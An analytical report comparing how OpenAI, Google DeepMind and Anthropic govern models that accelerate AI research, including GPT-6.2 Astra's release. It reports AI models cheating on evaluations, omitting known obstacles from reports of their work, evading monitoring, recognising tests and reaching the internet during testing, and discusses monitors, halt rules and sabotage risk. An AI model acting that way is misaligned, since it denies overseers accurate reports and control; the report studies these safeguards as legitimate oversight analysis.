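Ordering a halt may take much longer than carrying it out. Under monitoring rules OpenAI described in August, the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. An automated researcher could do a lot in an hour. OpenAI has since removed the wait for the most obvious kind of escape. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according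 to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

OpenAI can apply these rules without first deciding whether a model is as useful as a mid-career engineer, which is an important advantage over a threshold. The rules also cover the internal use that the High threshold leaves out. But they are not part of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has yet to rewrite, so it is unclear how the two would interact if OpenAI found that a model had reached High or Critical.

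In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, will examine its safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment. Under the framework, OpenAI's board can also reverse its leadership's deployment decisions.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind applies the same deployment conditions to a model that accelerates AI research and to one that automates it. Before releasing either model or putting it to high-risk internal use, the company must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. A safety case must support that judgement, and an internal governance body must accept it. The safeguards may include limits on what the model can do, monitoring, audits, alignment training and measures against large-scale misuse.

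Google DeepMind does not require a safety case before further development. It can keep training a model that has reached either level as long as it considers the security of the weights adequate. The company says it chooses deployment safeguards according to which deployments could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's experience suggests that a model still in training could also have opportunities to cause such harm. The model that broke into Hugging Face was undergoing tests, and companies now also give models tools and let them run code during training.

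Even for internal use, Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires a safety case only after the model has already been doing the work that the case is supposed to justify. A model reaches this level only after staff have used it to speed up AI progress substantially. That use would surely count as high-risk, since the company gives automated AI research as an example of high-risk use. The company could still use the safety case to decide whether the work should continue, or whether staff may use the model more widely.

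The lower level for models that can get around basic oversight partly fills this gap. Once a model reaches it, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including from internal use. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning in high-risk uses. A model could reach this level long before it speeds up research, so the assessments may begin in time.

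The automation level avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do. But Google DeepMind sets a fixed time for only one test, before a new model's first external release. It says it also assesses models during development "as appropriate". If staff used a new model internally for months before release, the company would have to run one of those earlier assessments to know that it needed a safety case.

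### Anthropic's written case and its Risk Reports

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" about any model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. The company had to identify the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would draw on evidence about the model's abilities, its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring. Anthropic expected to require a similar document at its upper threshold, where AI dramatically accelerated progress.

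Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard applied to models that could help a novice make biological weapons, but neither AI research threshold required it. To meet it, Anthropic needed several layers of defence against misuse, tests by people trying to defeat them, and a way to fix weaknesses quickly. The company could give vetted users a less restricted version of the model. For AI research, it aimed to control the model's own behaviour and did not try to control what customers asked for.

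Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, it would first look for a stopgap that gave equal protection, such as blocking certain answers. If that failed on the deployment side, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If security fell short, Anthropic would pause the training of any model at least as capable until it met the security standard. According to a footnote, training could then resume even if the deployment safeguards were not ready.

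In the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic instead recommends that every frontier developer at the AI research threshold make a strong argument covering the risks from customers, thieves, insiders and misaligned models. Its own, separate plans include the security projects and activity logs described earlier, systematic alignment assessments of its models, and internal testers who can find more ways around its filters than the participants in its bug bounty programme. These plans may well make its models safer, but the company does not have to complete any of them before it releases a model or lets staff use it.

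Anthropic's main formal duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must describe its safeguards and the remaining risk, say whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. The reports cover all its public models and some internal ones, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic deploys a much riskier model internally between reports, it has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish an analysis. Staff may therefore use the model for some time before outsiders learn of the risk.

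The one definite effect of crossing the AI research threshold is that Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers the model and the company has redacted information important to judging the risk. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They can publish their disagreements.

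This review can embarrass the company, but a release does not have to wait for it. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report and hopes eventually to have the review finished before its board considers the report. Anthropic also does not tie Risk Reports to releases. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next.

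It is also unclear whether Anthropic's announcement in November triggered the duty to get an outside review. The company said it had met the threshold because of the models it expected to build, but the duty applies once a report covers a model that has crossed it. On a strict reading, Anthropic would not have to get a review for its next report, due by February 2027, even though the rule is meant to bring in outsiders at this point.

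### Why weapons bring filters and research does not

The AI research threshold rarely leads to filters on customers' requests, for good reason. The developer is usually the user best placed to cause the danger, and filtering outside customers' questions would not restrict its own work.

Ordinary AI research is lawful and useful, and universities, hospitals and small companies all train models. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day for help with training code, and 1,000 come from a hostile military programme. If those 1,000 look like the rest, a filter that blocks half of them will also block about half of the other 999,000. A filter for weapons requests, by contrast, can look for a few subjects that most customers never raise, so it can stop many dangerous requests while inconveniencing few people.

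Hacking falls somewhere in between, since a thief and a software company's own security team may ask a model to find the same flaw. OpenAI still requires safeguards against misuse at its High threshold for cybersecurity, so having good uses cannot be the whole explanation. The difference may be how directly the harm follows. A working attack can do damage as soon as someone launches it, while better training code is dangerous only if someone uses it to build a dangerous model, which also takes chips, data and probably months of work.

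Developers can also restrict customers in ways other than filtering. OpenAI's examples of safeguards against misuse include identity checks, usage limits, and monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. A hostile laboratory running thousands of AI researchers for weeks would stand out by its volume of requests, even if each one looked innocent. An honest start-up might look the same, but the developer could ask a few hundred very large customers who they are, which it could not do with millions of small ones.

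Two of the companies allow for such measures, but neither says which restrictions it would impose. Google DeepMind lists preventing large-scale misuse among the safeguards for a model at its AI research levels, and Anthropic's advice to the industry covers customers backed by leading states.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

All three companies allow themselves to take other developers into account. OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

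Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can do when it decides whether to release a model that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. For AI research, Google DeepMind's deployment conditions leave out this factor and include the model's own tendencies. When setting security, it may still accept a level below the one it recommends if this at least matches the security of similar models elsewhere, or if it believes the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

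Google DeepMind is right to treat deployment differently here. A terrorist needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little. Sabotage does not work that way. Suppose that each of two companies runs a research model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe from inside, and that the chances are independent. One company alone creates a 5% risk, but both together create a risk of

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 9.8%

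The second company nearly doubles the danger, no matter how careless the first one is. OpenAI does not exclude AI research from its exception, but the exception's condition about overall risk should rule out such a case if OpenAI applies it honestly.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's promise to delay has depended on the competition. The promise applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its AI research threshold.

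| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction in risk |
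| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| At least one competitor is close and careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not in the policy but follows from the others, and it is probably the most likely situation in a race. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from both promises to delay. Uncertainty about competitors also makes the promises less likely to apply, because each requires clear or strong evidence about companies that keep their best models secret.

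Anthropic's November announcement could in principle have triggered the first promise, since that promise covers models that the company will "imminently develop". Anthropic would also have needed clear evidence that nobody else was close, which would be difficult to find because OpenAI says AI agents already do much of its research.

### Why Anthropic gave up its earlier promise

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. But it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent measures and created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The 2026 rewrite reversed the default, so Anthropic is now free to go ahead unless one of the listed situations applies.

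Anthropic said in its account of the rewrite that thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

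This explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade others to act, but not why it should relax its own rules. The old policy dealt sensibly with uncertainty by treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that it hadn't. Anthropic says it followed this approach and introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost.

Anthropic's second reason was political. It had hoped governments would recognise the danger by the time models reached the higher thresholds and help impose safeguards that no company could manage alone. Instead, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic feared the higher standards might be impossible to meet without collective action, and quoted RAND's view that SL5 security was "currently not possible".

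That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the minimum security level at the upper AI research threshold was closer to SL4, though Anthropic expected that it might need more. But part of Anthropic's difficulty in 2026 was that it had not reached SL4 either, and more money or a slower pace might have helped it get there.

The argument about competition is the strongest. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful rivals might set the pace, and Anthropic might lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. A pause would also sacrifice more progress as research sped up. A company progressing at twice its old rate would lose six months of progress at the old rate by pausing for three months.

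However, every leading developer can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none of them will stop. The argument also depends on facts that the company would struggle to judge impartially, such as how reckless its rivals are and how much good it does by staying ahead. Sceptics like Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic really wanted a slowdown, have reason to ask what evidence would persuade it to pause.

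The timing is also open to criticism. Anthropic published the new policy two weeks after admitting that it was finding it hard to rule out the lower AI research threshold. Crossing that threshold would not have stopped the company, because it already had ASL-3 security and had just published a report on the risk of sabotage. If it had crossed the upper threshold, however, the old rules would have required it to stop training and deploying such models until its security was strong enough.

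Anthropic replies that it changed the rules openly, before it reached the higher levels. It could have defined the missing ASL-4 and ASL-5 standards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would betray the purpose of the policy. It also argues that public goals and regular reports can motivate staff to improve safety without a threat to stop. The reports must also describe any gap between the company's own measures and those it recommends for the industry.

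Openness is better than quietly making a promise meaningless, and a commitment has limited value if a company would break it under pressure. But reports put pressure on Anthropic only if someone acts on them, whereas the old promise gave its safety staff a rule they could cite when a launch was approaching. In April 2026, the company added that it would "strongly consider" a pause in situations its commitments do not cover, but this does not oblige it to pause.

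If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry to be high, and justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its own models add little, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This requirement still guards against a self-serving argument. Because the trustees are independent, it is a stronger check than OpenAI or Google DeepMind describes for its own exception.

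### Security and restrictions compared

| Framework | Security | External release | Internal use | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | High controls | Report on misalignment; no specific safeguards | No specific safeguards | Allowed with High controls |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Standard not yet written | Adequate safeguards | Not clearly separated from development | Halt until a Critical standard exists, then adequate safeguards |
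| OpenAI, rules for each stage (November 2026) | Sealed-off research systems | Review | Review, alignment tests and monitoring | No live internet access during frontier training |
| Google DeepMind, both AI research levels (April 2026) | SL3 or SL4, or another level it judges adequate | Safety case | Safety case if high-risk | Adequate security only |
| Anthropic, lower threshold (2025) | ASL-3 | Written case on misalignment | Written case on misalignment | ASL-3 security |
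| Anthropic, upper threshold (2025) | At least ASL-4 | Written case expected | Written case expected | At least ASL-4 security |
| Anthropic, own plans (July 2026) | Research projects and public goals | Risk Reports; delay only in two competitive situations | Activity logs and Risk Reports | Delay only in the same two situations |
| Anthropic, advice to the industry (July 2026) | Roughly SL4 | Strong argument about users | Strong argument about insiders and misaligned models | No separate condition |

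AI research thresholds are commonly read as bringing stronger security but seldom restricting release. That reading fits OpenAI's High threshold best. It is also broadly right about customers' experience. They might notice no difference when using a model that has crossed the threshold, because none of the companies promises to filter requests for help with AI research.

These thresholds do more than trigger security requirements. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model cannot go on sale until the company has accepted a safety case. The conditions on internal use matter most for sabotage. Security has less weight in Anthropic's current policy, which does not bind the company even to a particular level of security. At OpenAI's Critical threshold, development itself has to stop.

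How much a safety case or a written argument restricts a company depends on who can reject it. At all three companies, that decision normally rests with insiders who are also responsible for the company's success. The frameworks would allow a reviewer to block a release for months over a safety case or to approve it in an afternoon, depending on how demanding the reviewer is.

The frameworks place the fewest conditions on further development. Below OpenAI's Critical threshold, a company that has secured its model weights can usually train the next model, although OpenAI has begun to restrict how it does so. But if research is advancing faster than oversight, the next model is the main concern.

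## OpenAI's release of a model above its High threshold

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model rated High for AI self-improvement. Customers could use it in ChatGPT, in the coding tool Codex and through OpenAI's API, where the company also cut the price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday work. Sol did not reach High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

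Both models also have a Critical rating for cybersecurity and a High rating for biology and chemistry. Comparing them with OpenAI's earlier models helps to separate the effects of the three ratings:

| Model | Date of system card | AI self-improvement | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | Below High | High | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Below High | Critical | High |
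| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | Below High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra is the first model above this threshold that it is deploying "externally". This wording leaves open whether OpenAI's staff had already used another such model, though they had certainly been using Astra. An automated researcher is most dangerous inside the company, so any added danger from Astra probably began before the public learned of the rating.

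### How OpenAI tests for High

OpenAI introduced its current tests of AI research skill with GPT-5.6. Models were nearing the top score on one of the older tests, and another contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the five replacements:

| Test | What the model has to do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
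| Internal research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness and speed |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one chip | Share of training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model at a set skill within five hours | Progress from the raw model towards a finished version |
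| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning competition problems | Rank among strong solutions |

The debugging test comes closest to OpenAI's daily work. Each bug originally took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In some tasks, the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour in past experiments without being told what to look for, which requires more judgement than repairing code. OpenAI expects debugging to improve early as models get better at research, because it involves searching through a lot of information but rarely building anything new.

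GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on this test, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI considered that below its "indicative threshold" for High, though solving a few of the remaining nine bugs might have been enough to reach it. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High 11 weeks later. The November decision may also have been close, since the model's predecessor had come fairly close and its smaller counterpart fell short, but there may instead have been a large jump in ability between the two versions.

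OpenAI is right to call the line indicative, because High depends on whether a model helps each researcher as much as a mid-career assistant would. Suppose, hypothetically, that researchers spend a fifth of their time on bugs like these. A model that instantly fixed 78% of them would save researchers about 16% of their time, far less than a full-time assistant could contribute. The debugging score is therefore useful mainly as evidence of what else the model can do.

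The other tests have similar limits. On NanoGPT, the best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it cuts training time to about 28% of the original. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that the result does not show that the model could plan and carry out a frontier training run. On PostTrainBench Lite, a model gets full marks for matching the finished version and no extra credit for beating it. All five tests set the goal in advance, so none shows whether a model can choose a research question worth pursuing.

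Remarks from OpenAI suggest that its models were already useful researchers by September. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considered the model the automated research intern he had wanted. An intern is less skilled than a mid-career engineer, so this is compatible with a rating below High. OpenAI also estimates that its agents do three days of work for every day of human work. Because the High threshold is equivalent to one assistant per researcher, this estimate is harder to reconcile with a rating below High, unless much of the agents' work is of low value.

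### Outside checks

It is unclear whether anyone outside OpenAI checked the High rating. The GPT-6 Astra card describes only OpenAI's own tests of self-improvement, while for cybersecurity it also reports results from Irregular, a security company. Irregular found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 challenges involving flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR did examine GPT-5.6 Sol's research skill, but against a higher bar. According to R&D World, it concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR reached this verdict even though Sol's cheating had made its main measurement almost useless. The model's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated:

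- as failures: about 11 hours
- as successes: more than 270 hours
- left out: 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400

METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. It could still rule out Critical, which is far above High, but a similar spread would make it very hard to judge whether a model had just reached High. The spread would also make it harder to apply the proposal that OpenAI halt development when a model's time horizon passes two months. At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks, so whether a model is judged to have passed that limit could depend on how the evaluator treats cheating.

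Outsiders can test hacking more easily because an expert can repeat an attack and see whether it works. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. After the November release, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that the new model had passed every test in the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated corporate network. For biology, OpenAI invited two leading pandemic scientists to see what dangerous ideas they could get from the model, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

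An outside check on self-improvement would need access to OpenAI's private experiments and to staff who could say how much the model helped them. The four groups that OpenAI is now letting in might get that access, but their announced task doesn't require them to check whether OpenAI correctly judged if a model had reached the High threshold.

### What the rating added

The only specific precaution tied to this rating is OpenAI's High security controls, which already applied to GPT-5.6 Sol in July because of that model's ratings for cybersecurity and biology. On paper, then, the new rating did not require OpenAI to protect GPT-6.2 Astra any better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released four months earlier.

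Most of OpenAI's stronger precautions came with the Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything it does and alignment tests that can block internal use. OpenAI also restricted internal use for a period before making the model widely available to staff as a coding agent. These measures would help contain an automated researcher, but OpenAI introduced them because it feared hacking by malicious users and by the model itself.

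| Precaution | In place by | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| High security controls | GPT-5.6 | High ratings in cybersecurity and biology |
| Encrypted copies and stricter isolation | GPT-6 Astra | Critical rating in cybersecurity |
| Monitoring of internal use, with alerts to staff who can stop the work | GPT-6 Astra | Critical rating in cybersecurity and the Hugging Face breach |
| Alignment tests that can block internal use | GPT-6 Astra | Critical rating in cybersecurity |
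| Monitoring of customers' agents for misaligned behaviour | GPT-6 Astra | Critical rating in cybersecurity |
| Refusals, blocks and bans for dangerous biology requests | GPT-5.6 | High rating in biology |
| Threat model for AI self-improvement | GPT-6.2 | High rating in self-improvement |

The clearest addition in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a threat model for self-improvement, an account of how that ability could lead to harm. OpenAI's September card had threat models only for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity. The addition is useful because a company cannot sensibly choose safeguards before deciding what they should prevent.

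OpenAI also increased its monitoring and alignment checks, which Mowshowitz discusses in connection with the self-improvement rating. OpenAI wrote in its assessment summary that it had strengthened internal safety and security against malicious people and unauthorised behaviour by misaligned models. It had set the threshold because of a different danger, the acceleration of research. Monitoring might catch a model that sabotages an experiment, but it would not slow down a model that does what researchers ask.

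It is hard to say how many of the November improvements OpenAI would have made anyway. OpenAI said it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both GPT-6.2 models, although only Astra was High for self-improvement. The safeguards the two models share probably have more to do with their Critical rating than with Astra's High rating. The day after the release, OpenAI also published rules for each stage, which would have applied to Astra even if it had been below High.

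Customers seem to have noticed the cybersecurity rating more than the self-improvement rating. EconoTimes reported that stricter cyber safeguards might affect some people who look for software flaws or test security for a living. There is no sign that OpenAI imposed an equivalent safeguard for self-improvement, such as a limit on requests to design training runs or debug machine learning code. OpenAI also lowered Astra's price, which made help with such work cheaper.

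One measure for customers does bear on AI research: OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. A rival could use distillation to acquire some of Astra's skill without stealing its weights, so these protections partly address a risk that security controls do not. OpenAI would have good commercial reasons to want them even if Astra had been below High.

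### Credit and doubt

Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting that Astra had crossed the threshold "rather than dodging", and thought the crossing was to be expected. He thought the extra monitoring and alignment checks had some value, but doubted they would be enough "if it mattered most".

OpenAI deserves credit for admitting that the model crossed the threshold, because the definition of High is loose enough that the company could probably have defended a lower rating for a while. But the admission did the company little harm. It already had the required security, it could still sell the model, and a High rating for research skill may even appeal to customers who want help with difficult projects. A Critical rating would test OpenAI's candour much more, because it can halt development.

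The doubt is largely about how far to trust the alignment tests. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of them. In September, it had presented GPT-6 Astra as a clear improvement. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. On this view, similar scores mean that OpenAI kept most of the gains while making its models more capable.

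Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion. He already considered GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned", and he expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models grow more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If models are getting better at recognising tests while the stakes rise, a steady score means that safety is falling behind.

The number of serious incidents depends on how many tasks a model is given as well as how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one research task out of 10,000. If staff give it 50,000 tasks a month, they can expect five incidents. If they give its successor ten times as many tasks because it is more capable, they can expect 50, even though its alignment score is the same. A company whose model crosses an AI research threshold is likely to delegate more, so the rate of misbehaviour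 must fall to keep the number of incidents steady.

One of the new faults is particularly awkward for research. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This can cause harm even if the model has no hidden aim. A customer who asks for a website will probably notice if part of it is missing, but a researcher who asks whether a new training method works may not notice that the model left out several crashed runs, and may build the next month's experiments on the result.

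OpenAI also found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests, which weakens one of the main safeguards for internal use. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but expects them to become less useful where they matter most. His criticism supports seeking independent evidence about the model's aims, but it does not show that Astra has sabotaged anything.

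### How far the case generalises

GPT-6.2 Astra's release confirms that reaching OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement does not prevent a model from being released. Earlier ratings in other areas had already led OpenAI to adopt the required security, so the new rating's most definite effects were a public declaration and a threat model. This complicates the common view that crossing such a threshold mainly means stronger security.

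The self-improvement threshold can still require something new. A model that was High for self-improvement but below High in every other category would need OpenAI's High security controls solely because of its self-improvement rating. Such a model may be rare, since skill at AI research usually comes with skill at finding software flaws. But a company could build a narrow system for designing training methods without training it to hack or teaching it much biology, and the self-improvement rating would matter a great deal for that system.

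OpenAI partially paused before GPT-6 Astra, which had reached Critical for cybersecurity, but easily released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had only reached High for self-improvement. Because the two models reached different levels, this contrast doesn't show that OpenAI takes hacking more seriously than AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) provides a fairer comparison. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models with a High rating for cybersecurity too, though with safeguards against misuse that it does not require for AI research.

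OpenAI rates each model separately, but a research group can use many copies of a cheap model, or have an expensive one plan the work and cheaper ones carry it out. Sol's rating suggests that Sol helps researchers less than a mid-career assistant would, but it does not measure how much faster research would go if every researcher had a hundred copies of Sol working under Astra's direction.

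## Where the frameworks already reach beyond AI research

None of the three companies restricts a model simply for being good at science. Anthropic comes closest, because its AI research threshold has formally covered several other fields since February 2026, but the company tests only AI research. Anthropic also has a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI has begun testing scientific creativity in biology, and it offers its specialised life-science model only to organisations it has vetted.

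### Anthropic's "key domains"

When Anthropic added its AI research threshold in October 2024, it said that skill at AI research might give early warning of models that could automate research in other fields. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) extends the threshold to some of those fields. The threshold now covers models that can fully automate, or "dramatically accelerate", the work of large, first-rate research teams in "key domains", meaning fields in which fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

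The threshold does not cover science in general, because Anthropic picks the fields by their consequences. A model that could do the work of all the world's archaeologists would fall outside it. But the list is open-ended, and a field's consequences can be hard to foresee. Automated materials science, which Anthropic does not name, could count as a key domain because it might give one country much better batteries, chips and armour.

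For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, and it gives two reasons. First, AI research probably suits the strengths of current models and is easier to assess than other fields. Second, faster AI research could by itself make all the other dangers in the policy develop very quickly.

The first reason, a practical one, is that Anthropic can give a model the same tasks as its own staff, on its own computers, and compare the results. It has no team of fusion engineers to compare a model with, and many experiments in energy and robotics need physical equipment.

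The second reason is sound only if skill at AI research comes first, and it may not, because a company can train a model further on data from a single field. In June 2026, OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by giving its general model, GPT-5.5, extra training in the life sciences. The score on a test of linking changes in laboratory procedures to their results rose from 55.8% to 63.2%. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) relies on GPT-5.5's rating for AI self-improvement because the new data was unrelated to AI research. The gain was modest, but no one could have foreseen it from a test of AI research. A gain from extra training in weapons engineering could be missed in the same way.

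Anthropic has also done little to define the threshold outside AI. It rewrote the part about AI research twice between February and July, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the other fields in almost the same words as before. Both of its tests for whether it has crossed the threshold concern AI: whether models could replace its own researchers, and whether they have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic does not rule out declaring the threshold crossed on other grounds, but its staff have no comparable description of what to look for in robotics.

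The wider wording has had some effect, since Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered automated research in any field. METR accepted the report's conclusion partly because there were no public reports of Claude Opus 4.6 automating a key field. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about commercial energy research, where a company would want to advertise such a success, but much weaker evidence about weapons development, where a government would probably keep it secret.

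The safeguards have a similar gap. Anthropic's own plans for this threshold include logging its AI development and auditing its models' alignment, which would do little to stop a customer from using Claude to speed up missile design. Its advice to the industry is broader, because it asks for a strong argument about customers that would have to cover missile design too.

### Replacing a rare expert

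Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The upper one concerns novel weapons, and it is in effect a threshold for research skill in one hazardous field. A model crosses it by being able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic defines each part of this test:

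| Part of the test | Anthropic's definition, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Team using the model | Has millions of dollars and help from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Expert the model replaces | One of a small number of world-leading specialists, for example hundreds |
| Work the team must be able to complete | The whole project, from designing the agent to spreading it |
| Possible harm | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
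| Point of comparison | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

This is a substitution test, but it requires far less automation than the one for AI research. The model only has to fill the role that a dangerous team cannot fill for itself, whereas to cross the AI research threshold by substitution, it must be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff.

A small contribution can matter a great deal if it removes the main obstacle. If 300 people in the world had the necessary expertise and one in a hundred would help make a weapon, at most three programmes could each recruit a specialist. Once a model can do the specialist's part, the limit becomes the number of groups with enough money and trained staff, which may be much larger.

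The comparison with 2023 is also useful because it measures cumulative change from a fixed starting point. Anthropic's old test for AI research, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, became harder to pass as staff handed more work to AI. A test that compared each new weapons-relevant model with its immediate predecessor would have the opposite fault of missing a large change made up of small steps.

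In February, Anthropic's threshold required a model to "significantly help" dangerous groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The July wording is stricter about what the model must do but less strict about how bad the result must be. A model that halved the time an expert team needed might have met the February description of the ability, but it would not meet the July one if the team still needed its expert. But a weapon that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 now counts, whereas the February wording required a much worse disaster.

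Crossing this threshold limits what customers can do. Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards to a wider set of uses, covering the most likely routes to a novel weapon. Those safeguards include filters, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also says it will identify the most worrying routes, work out how governments could detect and respond to them, and share its advice with policymakers.

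Wider filters will inconvenience more honest scientists. People who design vaccines or inhaled medicines need some of the same knowledge as people who design weapons, and the overlap is probably greater at the frontier of research than in questions about known agents. The exemptions become more important as the filters widen, so Anthropic may increasingly have to judge who is asking as well as what they ask.

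Anthropic's promise on novel weapons is firmer than anything it offers customers or the public at its AI research threshold, where it plans no filters. But it is weaker than its promise on known weapons, where Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic makes no such prediction for novel weapons. The standard it recommends for those would probably include security able to stop leading state hacking groups.

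### OpenAI's tests of scientific creativity

OpenAI has begun to use harmless problems to test the research skills needed to invent a weapon, because having a team build one as a test would be unsafe. Turner quotes OpenAI's descriptions of two of these tests, Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench, from the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory.

Bio-Probe measures whether a model can predict the outcome of an experiment. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The academics had not yet shared the results publicly, so a model could not have learned the answers from published papers. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis.

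OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help researchers choose which ideas to test. Good predictions could speed up research without making laboratory work faster, and they would be as useful to a weapons programme as to a hospital. If a laboratory has 100 ideas, ten of them correct, and can afford to test ten, choosing at random will find one correct idea on average. A model that made its choices three times as accurate would help it find three for the same money.

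Bio-Probe has only 21 results, so it can detect only large differences in skill. If OpenAI scored each prediction as simply right or wrong, a model guessing at random with even odds would get 15 or more right about one time in 25. Results from the same academic may also resemble one another, which would make the effective number of results smaller.

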